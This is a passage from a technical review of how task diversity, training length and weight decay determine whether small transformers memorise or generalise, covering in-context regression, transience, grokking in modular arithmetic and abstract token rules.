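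The number of tasks can also be confounded with the amount of data. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, derived exact equations for how a similar linear layer learns, but every training sequence in their set-up has its own task, so adding tasks always adds data. Lu and colleagues avoid this by varying the two separately. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) does the same and also controls how the training tasks are distributed across directions.

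Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, made directions the definition of diversity. Each group of training tasks in their theory occupies its own low-dimensional subspace, a flat slice through the space of all tasks. One group might use only the first five coefficients and another only the next five. Kwon and colleagues proved that, given long enough inputs, the best linear attention layer handles any task that combines directions from the groups, even though no training task mixed them. If the groups together cover q directions and the new tasks are tilted out of these by an angle θ, the expected squared error is

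q·sin²θ + σ².

With q = 10 and no noise, the error is 2.5 at a tilt of 30° and 10 at a tilt of 90°, where the model does no better than always predicting zero. A transformer with the GPT-2 design showed the same pattern, and did so for some curved functions too. For those, training on multiples of three separate functions was enough for the network to handle mixtures of them.

The theory also explains part of the faster learning that *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* reports for mixtures of function classes. As with shared features in simple multi-task networks, the network first learns the directions that two groups have in common, then quickly learns the rest. This shortens the slow early phase by at most about 17%, and not at all if the groups share all or none of their directions.

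Covering every direction is not always enough. Goddard and colleagues' transformers did not handle the whole sphere when trained on a 15° cap, even though the cap extends a little way in all ten directions. Kwon and colleagues' theorem assumes unlimited examples and a model that can do little besides correct an average. A deeper network can learn that tasks always lie inside the cap and use this to make better predictions there. Training tasks seem to need to cover all the relevant directions and also be spread widely enough that such a specialised rule gives no advantage.

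### How general is the general solution?

A network that matches ridge on new tasks isn't necessarily running a textbook regression algorithm. Raventós and colleagues also drew the coefficients from a Laplace distribution, in which very small and very large values are more common than in a normal distribution. The threshold was again between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, and above it the network approached the best predictor for Laplace tasks, which is not ridge. The network had learned the overall distribution of tasks from a finite sample, and its general method relied on that distribution.

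Such a method can fail when the distribution changes. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer trained on least-squares problems did badly when the outputs came from an unfamiliar distribution, although gradient descent on the same problems was unaffected. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that predictions were nearly perfect on familiar distributions but abruptly became much worse after a moderate shift, in cases where least squares remains exact. So training on more tasks produces a method that is general within one distribution of tasks and inputs, and it may be much less general than the formula for ridge regression would suggest.

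### What regression leaves out

The shift from memorising to generalising also occurs outside regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds it consistently across several settings, including one where the network predicts draws of balls from urns. Goddard and colleagues found thresholds for task spread in a classification task and in functions computed by a small neural network, at half-angles between 60° and 135°. But all these tasks have features that make the question easier to answer than it would be for language.

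In each experiment, the tasks belong to one family and a single compact method solves them all. A mixture of translation, arithmetic and chess may have no such method, and even a large total number of tasks could include only a few examples of some kinds. The regression tasks also appear equally often in training, while some tasks in ordinary text are far more common than others. A network might memorise the common ones and use a general method for the rest.

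The regression results also provide little evidence about circuits. dMMSE and ridge are descriptions of behaviour, and both have to combine the inputs and outputs of the examples before predicting, so a network that moves from one to the other could keep many of the same parts. Testing this would require ablation or patching on networks from both sides of the threshold, and Raventós and colleagues did not look for circuits.

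The threshold values also do not transfer to other settings. Even within regression, the required number of tasks depends on the size of the network, the strength of the weight decay and the number of coefficients. For language models, Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks, so there is no agreed way to count them.

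## General first, specialised later: the same networks over the course of training

When trained on few enough regression tasks, Raventós and colleagues' small network first moved towards ridge regression, the general solution, and later towards the memorising predictor, dMMSE. Whether the network looked general or specialised therefore depended on when training stopped. Researchers use the term transience for this pattern, in which a memorising solution replaces an earlier general one. Several theories try to explain both transience and the effect of task diversity, but they disagree about whether a network that has generalised will stay general.

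### An ability that disappears

The first evidence came from classification. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) gave networks a sequence of labelled items and asked for the label of a final item. A network can find the same item earlier in the sequence and copy its label, which works even for items that were not in its training data. It can also produce a label stored in its weights without using the sequence, but this works only for items it was trained on.

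Copying developed more readily when a few items in the data were common and many were rare. This is probably because, with enough rare items, the network never finishes memorising them, so copying continues to reduce the loss (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024, *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*).

Chan and colleagues also saw the copying ability fade. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) later found that networks that had learned to copy labels lost the ability if training went on long enough. These networks copied with an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and retrieves what came next.

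If memorising gives a lower training loss, that would explain why the network eventually memorises, but not why it learns the general solution first. In a 2024 model by Bryan Chan and colleagues, copying is at first more accurate than recall for rare items, but recall overtakes it once the network has seen each item often enough.

### Regression networks that pass through ridge

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* follows two-layer transformers through training on almost the same regression problem that Raventós and colleagues used. The number of training tasks ranged from 1 to 32,768. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge and then rose to that of dMMSE. With 362 or more, the error fell to that of ridge and was still there when training ended. Networks trained on 182 or 256 tasks finished between the two.

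The researchers also recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training and looked for the directions in which these predictions varied most. The direction with the second-most variation closely tracked the difference between dMMSE and ridge, although the analysis used neither formula. Networks trained on very few tasks moved straight to dMMSE. As the number of tasks grew, their paths bent further towards ridge before turning back, so the general solution influenced even networks that did not settle on it. All 512 sequences came from a task that every network had trained on, so the detour also changed how the networks handled familiar tasks.

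The explanation offered is a trade-off between loss and complexity, borrowed from Bayesian statistics. After n samples, each solution has a cost of roughly

n·L + λ·ln n,

where L is its average loss and λ its complexity, and the learner prefers the solution with the lower cost. Complexity here means roughly how many weights a solution effectively depends on. Researchers estimate it from how much the loss rises when the weights shift slightly. Because n grows much faster than ln n, complexity matters most early in training and loss matters most later.

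If dMMSE's loss is lower than ridge's by 0.01 but its complexity is higher by 50, the learner favours ridge until n reaches about 54,500. With more tasks, the loss difference might shrink to 0.001 and the complexity difference grow to 100, and the learner would then favour ridge until n reaches about 1.4 million.

The measurements partly support this account. The loss difference shrank as the number of tasks grew. Among networks that ended near dMMSE, complexity rose with the number of tasks, and it overtook the complexity of ridge at about the number of tasks where transience began. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks only approximated dMMSE. The researchers also measured complexity only in fully trained networks, so they did not observe it rising within a single network as it switched. The theory predicts that networks always switch from ridge to dMMSE eventually,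 so it doesn't explain why those trained on 362 or more tasks never did.

### A formula for the odds

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* develops the same trade-off into a formula that predicts a network's outputs. It treats the network as a learner that starts with a preference for simple predictors and revises it as evidence accumulates. After N training steps on D tasks, the log odds of the memorising predictor against the general one are

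η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ln 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β).

ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the average training loss, and K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorising and general predictors. The constant α accounts for networks learning less from each extra step than an ideal learner would, β sets how strongly complexity counts, and γ sets the weight of the evidence. The network's output should then be a mixture of the two predictors, in which the memorising one has a share of 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

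For illustration, suppose α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and the complexity term is 20, so that η = 0.1·√N − 20. After 10,000 steps, η is −10 and the memorising share is less than 0.01%. The share is 50% after 40,000 steps and over 99% after 62,500.

If doubling the number of tasks doubles the complexity term to 40, the halfway point moves from 40,000 steps to 160,000. If it also halves ΔL, the halfway point moves to 640,000. The formula therefore predicts that the time to specialisation grows faster than the number of tasks. If the two predictors became almost identical, ΔL would approach zero and the general solution could last indefinitely.

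The researchers tested the formula on regression, a version of the labelling task and an urn problem. In the urn problem, a network sees balls drawn from one of D urns and predicts the next ball. The memorising predictor works out which training urn the balls probably came from. The general predictor adds one to the count of each type of ball and converts the counts to proportions. If there are eight types and four of the first ten balls are red, the predicted chance that the next ball is red is (4 + 1)/(10 + 8), or about 28%.

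To estimate K_M and K_G, the researchers compressed the code and data for each predictor with several standard programs and used the smallest result. They fitted α, β and γ separately for each of 72 combinations of problem, network width and other settings, with 11 training runs per combination. The formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' regression predictions. The rank correlation between formula and network was 0.97 in the urn problem, and their average agreement in classification was 0.92. The formula also predicted runs that were not used for fitting.

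This is strong evidence that the formula has the right form, but weaker evidence about the cause. Without β, the formula penalised complexity far too heavily, so the networks' preference for short descriptions is milder than the standard theory assumes. The measure of description length also failed in three classification conditions, where the researchers had to multiply the length of the general program by five. Because the formula uses only a network's outputs, it can't show whether the two predictors correspond to separate circuits.

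The time to specialisation did grow faster than linearly in the urn problem, although with the largest numbers of tasks the switch came even later than predicted. These networks were trained with a gradually falling learning rate; with a constant one, they often stopped short of matching the memorising predictor. Raventós and colleagues measured slower growth, but this does not contradict the urn result, because they timed a network's closest approach to ridge rather than the point at which it became more like the memorising predictor than the general one.

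The paper also disputes the earlier conclusion that, above the diversity threshold, further training only brings a network closer to ridge. In regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks, predictions moved closer to both ridge and dMMSE during training, but they approached dMMSE faster. These networks may therefore be slowly specialising, but no run lasted long enough to show whether they would fully specialise.

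### A race between copying and recall

Nguyen and Reddy attribute the threshold to learning speed. They trained a transformer with one attention layer and an MLP on a simplified labelling task, in which each item has a random label of +1 or −1 and each sequence contains 100 examples. The network memorised the labels and never learned to copy when there were far fewer than about 10,000 item-label pairs, but learned to copy without memorising when there were far more.

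In their simplified model of this network, the attention layer does all the copying and the MLP does all the recall. Each produces a score for the label, and the network adds the scores. The circuits share no weights, but they compete because both learn from the same remaining error. The copying circuit learns according to

dw/dt = (m/ℓ)·(e^a − c·w), da/dt = (m/ℓ)·w·e^a,

where w is how strongly the copied label affects the answer, a is how sharply attention focuses on the matching item, ℓ is the number of examples in the sequence, and c lies between 0 and 1. The link to the other circuit is m, the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. It starts near one half. If the MLP memorises every label before copying has developed, m falls to zero and the copying circuit stops learning.

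The outcome therefore depends on which circuit finishes forming first. The time to learn copying is proportional to ℓ and doesn't depend on the number of pairs. When Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs alone, the time to memorise K pairs was proportional to K^0.7, so ten times as many pairs took five times as long. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold for K proportional to ℓ^(1/0.7), or about ℓ^1.43. The exponent measured in the full transformer was 1.41.

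Limited capacity can't explain this threshold, because the MLPs' error fell fast enough to indicate that they could memorise all 50,000 pairs in the largest set, five times the number at which the transformer switched to copying. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. In about 250 runs that differed only in their random seeds, networks either learned to copy fairly early or never did.

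In a random sequence, the correct label is slightly more likely to be the majority label, because the matching item is one of those counted. This gives the copying circuit a weak push in the right direction at the start of training. Another test removed this push by giving every sequence exactly 50 labels of each kind. Many more networks then failed to learn copying, and the threshold rose sharply.

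In this account, transience needs more than a long training run. Once copying works, little error remains and memorising slows down greatly, but it doesn't stop. Without weight decay on the attention layer, copying would simply remain alongside the memorised labels. With weight decay, the strength of copying settles where

r·e^(−w) = λ·w.

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay, and r measures the error that would remain if the network relied on recall alone. With λ = 0.001, w is about 5.2 while r is 1, and copying alone would give the right label with 99.5% confidence. Once memorising has reduced r to 0.001, w falls to 0.57 and the confidence to 64%. In the full transformer, Nguyen and Reddy saw transience only when they applied heavier weight decay to the attention layer than to the MLP.

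Weight decay can therefore remove a general circuit as well as favour one, because it penalises whatever the network no longer needs. Once the network has memorised all its training data, it no longer needs a general circuit to fit that data.

### One threshold for speed and one for capacity

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* finds that learning speed and capacity both play a role. The researchers traced the circuits that two-layer transformers use to predict sequences from ten-symbol Markov chains.

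The general circuit is an induction head. The first attention layer records which symbol came before each position. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what followed them. The memorising circuit begins the same way, but then averages information about all neighbouring pairs of symbols into a single vector that identifies the chain. The last MLP uses this vector to retrieve the chain's stored probabilities. Patching in the vector from a sequence generated by another chain made the network predict according to that other chain.

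So the two solutions use different circuits with some shared parts, and a network that switches between them can keep the first step. The memorising circuit's design can also support generalisation. In a reduced model without an induction head, a circuit of the same design learned to generalise when it had a large enough vector and trained on enough chains.

With fewer than about 94 chains, the network never forms the induction head and goes on to memorise. To test whether learning speed sets this threshold, the researchers reduced the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous symbol. This slowed the general circuit's learning without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. In another experiment, they sped up memorisation by giving the last MLP the identity of each sequence's chain, and the threshold rose tenfold. These interventions are the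 most direct evidence that learning speed can determine which solution a network reaches first.

With more than 94 chains, the general circuit forms first and the network later begins to memorise. The delay before memorisation grows with the number of chains, K, roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)². By this formula, the delay is four times as long with 6,000 chains as with 5,000, and 400 times as long with 6,900. Above 7,000, the network should stay general permanently, because it can't represent and retrieve so many chains.

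The evidence for this upper threshold is less direct, because the researchers extrapolated it from smaller numbers of chains. It is roughly consistent with the estimate of about 5,000 based on the fraction of chains memorised. In the reduced model, removing a hidden layer from the MLP that retrieves the probabilities lowered the limit tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that identifies the chain made almost no difference. The limit therefore seems to come mostly from the computation needed to use the stored chains.

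### How much data each solution needs

The accounts so far rely on fitted constants or on the details of a particular network. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, instead calculate how much data each solution needs. Their problem is the urn problem in different terms. Each document consists of words drawn at random from one of D topics, and each topic is a list of probabilities for V words.

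A specialised predictor has to estimate about D·V probabilities. With n words of training data in total, the best possible learner has an average excess loss of

D(V − 1)/(2n)

compared with one that knows the topics. The general predictor only has to learn how to turn word counts into predictions, which takes a table of V² numbers whatever the number of topics. Its excess loss is V²/(2n). It becomes useful when this is smaller than G, the amount by which the general rule improves on guessing all words equally. The two solutions therefore become available at about

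n = V²/(2G) for the general one and n = D·V for the specialised one.

If V = 32 and G = 0.25, the general solution becomes available at about 2,000 words. With 512 topics, the specialised solution needs about 16,000 words, so the general solution comes first and lasts until the training data has grown eightfold. With 16 topics, the specialised solution needs only about 500 words, and the general one never has an advantage. This resembles the break-even calculation, but with numbers to be estimated from data instead of bits to be stored.

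Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-block transformers with various vocabularies, numbers of topics and document lengths. When they plotted the loss on the training topics against n/(D·V), the curves for different networks coincided and fell at the predicted rate, with no fitted constants. On new topics, the loss began to fall at a point that did not depend on the number of topics, then rose again when n reached about D·V.

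They conclude that transience is inevitable as the training data grows, unless something limits the network's size or the training budget. But they varied the amount of data, not the number of training steps. They trained each network on a fixed set of documents and usually measured it when it did best on new documents from the training topics. Their theory predicts how much data makes specialising worthwhile, but not how long gradient descent takes to specialise. This may be why the amount of data needed in their theory grows only in proportion to the number of topics, while the time to specialisation in the urn experiments grew faster. Their argument for the general solution also assumes, without proof for transformers, that the network learns a simple table mapping counts to predictions.

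### Longer training and larger networks

The accounts make different predictions, and researchers have tested only some of them:

| Account | With longer training | With a larger network | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure* | Specialises eventually | No definite prediction | Networks switched with up to 128 tasks, but not with 362 or more |
| *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* | Specialises eventually, after a time that grows faster than the number of tasks | Specialises more readily | Growth in time confirmed for urns; wider MLPs memorised more |
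| Nguyen and Reddy | Loses the general circuit if weight decay acts on it | Depends on how size changes learning speeds | Transience confirmed with uneven weight decay; size not tested |
| *Distinct mechanisms* | Specialises below an upper limit, never above it | Upper limit rises | Lower threshold tested by intervention; upper one extrapolated |
| Cagnetta and Christensen | Specialises once there is enough data | No effect once the network is large enough | Confirmed for the amount of data, not for training time |

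The main disagreement is about networks trained on very many tasks. If they stay general because they lack capacity, more training won't change them, but a larger network trained on the same tasks should specialise. If they are only slow to specialise, the original network should do so too, given enough training. Nobody has yet distinguished these explanations by training networks of several sizes for long enough on more tasks than the supposed limit.

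The existing results on network size fit either view. Wider MLPs memorised more in the urn experiments, and the fitted β fell as width increased, which in the Bayesian account means that larger networks penalise complexity less. But a wider MLP also has more capacity, and the formula had to be refitted for each width, so it describes the effect of size without predicting it. If the cause were simply a shortage of storage, the threshold should rise with width, but it did not in Raventós and colleagues' main network. This result is less of a problem for *Distinct mechanisms*, because its reduced model was also sensitive to the number of layers available for retrieving what the network had stored.

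In grokking, the order is reversed, and a network memorises its training examples long before it finds a general solution. The basic form of the trade-off in *Dynamics of Transient Structure* does not explain this, because in that form complexity can only rise as training continues.

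## Modular arithmetic and abstract rules: small networks whose circuits are known

Grokking is easiest to study in modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 is 37. Researchers can work out which circuit a small network uses for such sums, so they can watch a general solution replace a memorising one inside the network as well as in its answers. Later experiments use more varied arithmetic, as well as abstract rules, to test whether variety in training changes the circuits.

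### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained two-layer transformers on part of a table of equations and tested them on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so a network could learn what the numbers meant only from the equations. In one run, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all its training equations right within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of solving the test equations for 100,000 steps, and took almost a million to solve nearly all of them.

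The delay was longer when the networks had less training data. On a related problem (combining rearrangements of five objects), networks trained on 25% to 30% of the table took 40% to 50% longer to generalise for each percentage point of the table removed from the training data. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the networks needed, compared with most of the other changes the researchers tried.

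### How a network adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the circuit in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles and finds the number whose angle matches the total.

At frequency k, the number a has the angle 360° · k · a/113. One of the network's frequencies was k = 14, which puts neighbouring numbers 44.6° apart. To add 100 and 50 at this frequency:

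1. Leaving out full turns, 100 has the angle 140.2° and 50 has the angle 70.1°.
2. The total is 210.3°.
3. Each possible answer gets a score, which is the cosine of the difference between its own angle and the total. The angle of 37 is also 210.3°, so 37 gets the highest possible score, 1.

The network stores each angle as its sine and cosine, and combines them using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y. Here that gives −0.77 × 0.34 − 0.64 × 0.94 = −0.86, which is the cosine of 210.3°.

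A single frequency is not enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones, because eight steps of 44.6° are almost a full turn, so the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores 1.4.

Removing any one of these frequencies from the output made the loss much higher, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. If each sum counts as a small task, the network uses one circuit for 12,769 tasks, most of which it never trained on.

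Nanda and colleagues also tracked the circuit during training. The network memorised its training sums in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes the rotation circuit grew steadily, but the loss on new sums hardly changed. It fell suddenly only in the last phase, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. The jump in accuracy therefore came at the end of a gradual change. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or another form of regularisation. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) similarly describes weight decay as a threshold for the formation of this circuit.

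### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that a network can fit its training data with either a memorising circuit or a general one. In their account, the network learns the memorising circuit faster, but the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Once both circuits exist, weight decay therefore shifts weight from the memorising circuit to the general one, much as it favours a shared feature over separate copies in simple multi-task networks.

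The number of training examples determines which circuit is more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that memorising adds 0.5 to the sum of squared weights for each example, and that the general circuit adds 800 regardless of the number of examples. The general circuit is then more efficient above 1,600 examples, the critical dataset size. This is the same break-even calculation as before, with weight in place of bits. Increasing weight decay tenfold would multiply the penalty on both circuits by ten, so the critical size would not change.

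Varma and colleagues tested both parts of this argument on addition modulo 113. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that used the rotation circuit did not. The researchers then further trained networks that already solved every sum, using only some of the sums. When this subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The subset size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. They call this ungrokking. It resembles transience, but it is caused by a smaller dataset rather than longer training.

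In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, by contrast, stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, probably because memorising also reduced the training loss there. In modular addition, both circuits can fit the training data perfectly, so weight decay only has to determine which one the network uses.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain why grokking can happen without weight decay. The million-step run that Power and colleagues reported used none. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias towards efficient circuits. They also leave open why the general circuit takes longer to learn.

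### Several operations in one network

The critical dataset size refers to the number of examples of a single operation. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 simultaneously, and in some runs also on the sum of two squares. The operations shared all layers except the last, where each had its own output weights. The networks generalised on every operation at all five non-zero strengths of weight decay, but never did so without weight decay.

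Adding the third operation slowed generalisation. At a weight decay of 0.5, networks took about 16,300 steps to generalise on addition when they learned two operations and about 26,300 when they learned three. This fits the suggestion that a new kind of task can add its own fixed overhead.

Xu also found that the output weights for different operations were nearly orthogonal, or pointed in unrelated directions. This is weak evidence of separate circuits, because it was true throughout training, and random weights in so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. The operations might still share a method. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of a single number, so a network can multiply by adding exponents, which it can do by rotation too. But the numbers would have to be in a different order around the circle than they are for addition, so the two operations could use the same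 method without using the same circuit.

### Varying the number of arithmetic tasks

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, made the number of tasks the main variable. Each of their tasks has two hidden coefficients, a and b, and the correct output for the inputs x and y is

z = ax + by (mod 29).

There are 29 × 29 = 841 such tasks. A transformer sees up to 32 examples from one task and has to predict each output from the examples before it.

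Six-layer networks trained on fewer than 256 tasks could apply those tasks to new inputs if they had trained on enough inputs, but they could not solve new tasks. With 256 or more training tasks, they could also solve new tasks, but their accuracy on the training tasks got worse. From this, He and colleagues infer that the networks had switched from picking tasks from a memorised list to working out each task from its examples. With exactly 256 training tasks, the ability to solve new tasks appeared and then faded during training, but with more tasks it lasted. Tasks that used a prime larger than 29 required more training tasks.

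The networks had two general methods for new tasks. Suppose the hidden coefficients are 5 and 7, and the examples show that (1, 2) gives 19 and (3, 1) gives 22. The new input (2, 4) is twice the first example, so its output is 2 × 19 = 38, or 9 modulo 29. He et al. call this ratio matching. It fails for the input (4, 3), which is not a multiple of either example. But (4, 3) is the sum of the two examples, so its output is 19 + 22 = 41, or 12 modulo 29. This second method, modular regression, can solve any input from two suitable examples, whereas ratio matching can solve at most a third of inputs even with ten examples.

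Four-layer networks used ratio matching when they had few examples and modular regression when they had many, while two-layer networks used only ratio matching. Training on many tasks led both kinds of network to learn a method that worked on new tasks, but the number of layers determined how good that method was.

He et al. also compared the internals of two-layer networks trained on different numbers of tasks, which the regression experiments did not do. In a network that could solve new tasks, one attention head arranged pairs of inputs in a circle of circles, ordered by exponent as in the rotation method for multiplication. This pattern broke down in networks trained on fewer tasks. This suggests that training on more tasks produced a different circuit, although the researchers did not ablate the heads to confirm it.

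Variety also made the tasks harder to learn. When the researchers picked tasks at random and mixed them freely in each batch, the loss usually got stuck. They had to choose tasks in groups of four with shared coefficients and include every task equally often in each batch. Having many tasks favoured the general method only once the network could learn them.

### Rules that hold for any token

In modular arithmetic, a network has to learn where each number belongs on a circle, whereas an abstract rule has to work for any tokens. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers with the GPT-2 Small architecture (12 layers and about 90 million weights) on two such rules, ABA and ABB. Each prompt contains a complete example followed by the first two tokens of a second one. Under ABA, the answer to "cat dog cat sun hat" is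 "sun", because the first and third tokens of the example match. Under ABB, the answer to "cat dog dog sun hat" is "hat". The actual tokens are arbitrary symbols, with a new selection for each prompt.

The patterns come from experiments with infants. *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the original study also found that simple recurrent networks could not learn the task.

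Li and Webb's transformers solved the task in two steps. The first step uses symbol abstraction heads, a term from *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). At the third token of the example, such a head attends to the earlier token that matches and copies mainly that token's position, not its identity. The resulting signal means "same as the first" or "same as the second", whatever the tokens are.

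Li and Webb found three such heads in the first layer. They tested these heads by patching activity between examples that end in the same token but follow different rules, such as "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat". The network's answer moved towards the one the other rule would give, so the heads must carry information about the rule, not just the last token.

The second step applies the rule to the unfinished example. At the last position, the early layers hold "sun" and "hat" in separate sets of directions, one for each role. The output layer reads from only one set. Depending on the rule, the middle layers either leave the activations unchanged or rotate them so that the other token moves into that set.

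The evidence for this rotation is less direct because it comes from decoding the activations rather than changing them. Li and Webb trained probes on prompts with one rule and tested them on prompts with the other. In the first five layers, the probes always identified which token had role A, even when this was the wrong answer under the new rule. From the eighth layer on, they always identified the right answer. The information therefore changes form between these layers, but the probes don't show how the network changes it.

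### The flip-rate test

Li and Webb compared networks by their flip rate, a single measure of how far a network relies on abstract roles. They first averaged the activations at the third token of the example over 1,000 ABA prompts, and did the same for 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. The ABB average minus the ABA average represents the change from one rule to the other, because the effects of particular tokens average out. They then added this difference to the activations for a new ABA prompt, or subtracted it for a new ABB prompt, at the third token only and in every layer at once. The flip rate is the proportion of prompts for which the network then gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires.

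For example, the network's prediction after "cat dog cat sun hat" should switch from "sun" to "hat", although no token has changed. Adding the same numbers to every prompt would be unlikely to work if the network recognised the rule separately for each combination of tokens. A high flip rate is therefore good evidence that the network uses one representation of the rule for all tokens. The test doesn't measure how the network applies the rule afterwards.

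### Four kinds of variety

Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways, and in each case more variety led to a higher flip rate:

| What varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Size of the vocabulary, with 2 rules | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
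| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | Near 0% when all are tied | 98% when none are |

The first result is the least informative. Networks trained on few prompts fitted their training data but failed on new prompts, so they had no general solution. The vocabulary had 10,000 tokens, and 200 prompts contain at most 800 different ones, so at least 92% of the vocabulary was missing from the training data.

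Tying tokens to roles is a better test, because accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near its ceiling even when all tokens were tied. If "cat" only ever appears in role A, a network that sees it in third place can identify the rule as ABA without comparing any tokens. With all tokens tied, the flip rate fell almost to zero. Li and Webb then swapped the roles, so that tokens from role A appeared only in role B. With a vocabulary of 100, networks trained on fully tied tokens failed this test.

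With a large enough vocabulary, networks passed the swapped test even when every token had been tied to a role in training. The shortcut was still available, but it requires storing a role for each token. That takes a hundred times as many entries with 10,000 tokens as with 100, whereas comparing two tokens takes the same machinery in both cases. We would expect this result from the break-even calculation, with tokens in place of tasks.

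A similar count may explain the effect of vocabulary size when no tokens are tied. With 100 tokens, the two rules have 19,800 possible examples, and each appears about 100 times in two million training prompts. With 500 tokens, each appears about four times, and with 10,000, most never appear. Learning the rule for each example separately therefore becomes impractical at roughly the point where the flip rate rises. Li and Webb did not test this explanation. They think networks with small vocabularies first rely on simple statistics of individual tokens, but they did not identify the circuit involved.

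The number of rules is the closest of the four measures to the number of tasks, but the two sets of rules also differed in length. The two rules were patterns of three tokens, while the ten rules were patterns of five, such as ABABA and ABCBB. Some of the longer patterns also contain a third symbol, which makes the number of possible examples much larger. The rise from 5% to 95% could be due to the extra rules, the longer examples or both. Training on two and on ten rules of the same length would separate these causes.

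### A late change that accuracy does not reveal

Li and Webb measured these flip rates when accuracy first reached 95%. Networks with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens had low flip rates at that point, but the rates rose sharply with much longer training. With 50 tokens, the flip rate took about 6.5 times as many steps to rise as accuracy did. Low variety therefore delayed the abstract mechanism in these networks but did not prevent it.

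This resembles grokking, except that in grokking a network fails on new examples until the general circuit takes over, whereas these networks already did well on new prompts. Their accuracy therefore did not show that the mechanism was changing.

The delay also raises a question for the theory of circuit efficiency. Li and Webb trained without weight decay, so some other pressure must have driven the late change. It could be the bias of gradient descent that Varma and colleagues suspect, or dropout, which Li and Webb did use and which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

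A much smaller transformer, with two layers and about 530,000 weights, took longer to become accurate but had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it did. Li and Webb argue that this is because the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. He and colleagues give a similar reason for why their two-layer networks went straight from pure memorisation to solving new tasks. But limited storage is unlikely to be the whole explanation for Li and Webb's result. With 50 tokens there are only 4,900 possible examples, and at 3.6 bits per weight the small network could store about 1.9 million bits. It may have had too few layers to use a stored list of examples, or have been slower to learn one.

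### Does the architecture matter?

The architecture of a network is one source of inductive bias, and transformers seem well suited to abstract rules because attention compares tokens directly. Li and Webb removed three features that might help, one at a time, and trained the altered transformers with a vocabulary of 10,000:

- When each position in the text had its own MLP weights, the flip rate was 100%.
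- When attention used the same weights to compare tokens and to copy information from them, it was also 100%.
- When a small learned network replaced the usual formula for comparing tokens, it was about 90% on average and varied more between runs.

They then tested a model without attention, a plain multilayer perceptron that received all the tokens at once and passed them through four hidden layers. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. Like the transformer's, its flip rate fell as more tokens were tied to one role. Li and Webb conclude that the variety of the data, not the architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms.

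The experiments show that attention is not necessary for this signature when the data are varied enough, but architecture may still matter. All the altered networks in the main comparison trained with a large vocabulary, where the ordinary transformer reached 100%, so any advantage of attention on less varied data would have been hard to see. The transformer also learned the task in about 20,000 steps, while the perceptron needed about 40,000. In He and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, the number of layers changed which general method the network learned.

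The same flip rate also doesn't imply the same circuit. In a transformer, the researchers could change just the activations at the third token. The perceptron has no separate positions, so they had to change its whole hidden state, which is a less specific test. Li and Webb say they do not know how the perceptron implements the rule.

The perceptron also had some helpful structure. It represented a token with the same numbers at every position and reused them to produce its output, which should make it easier to recognise repeated tokens and to copy tokens. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves that a perceptron without such sharing cannot learn rules of this kind for tokens absent from training, whereas transformers can.

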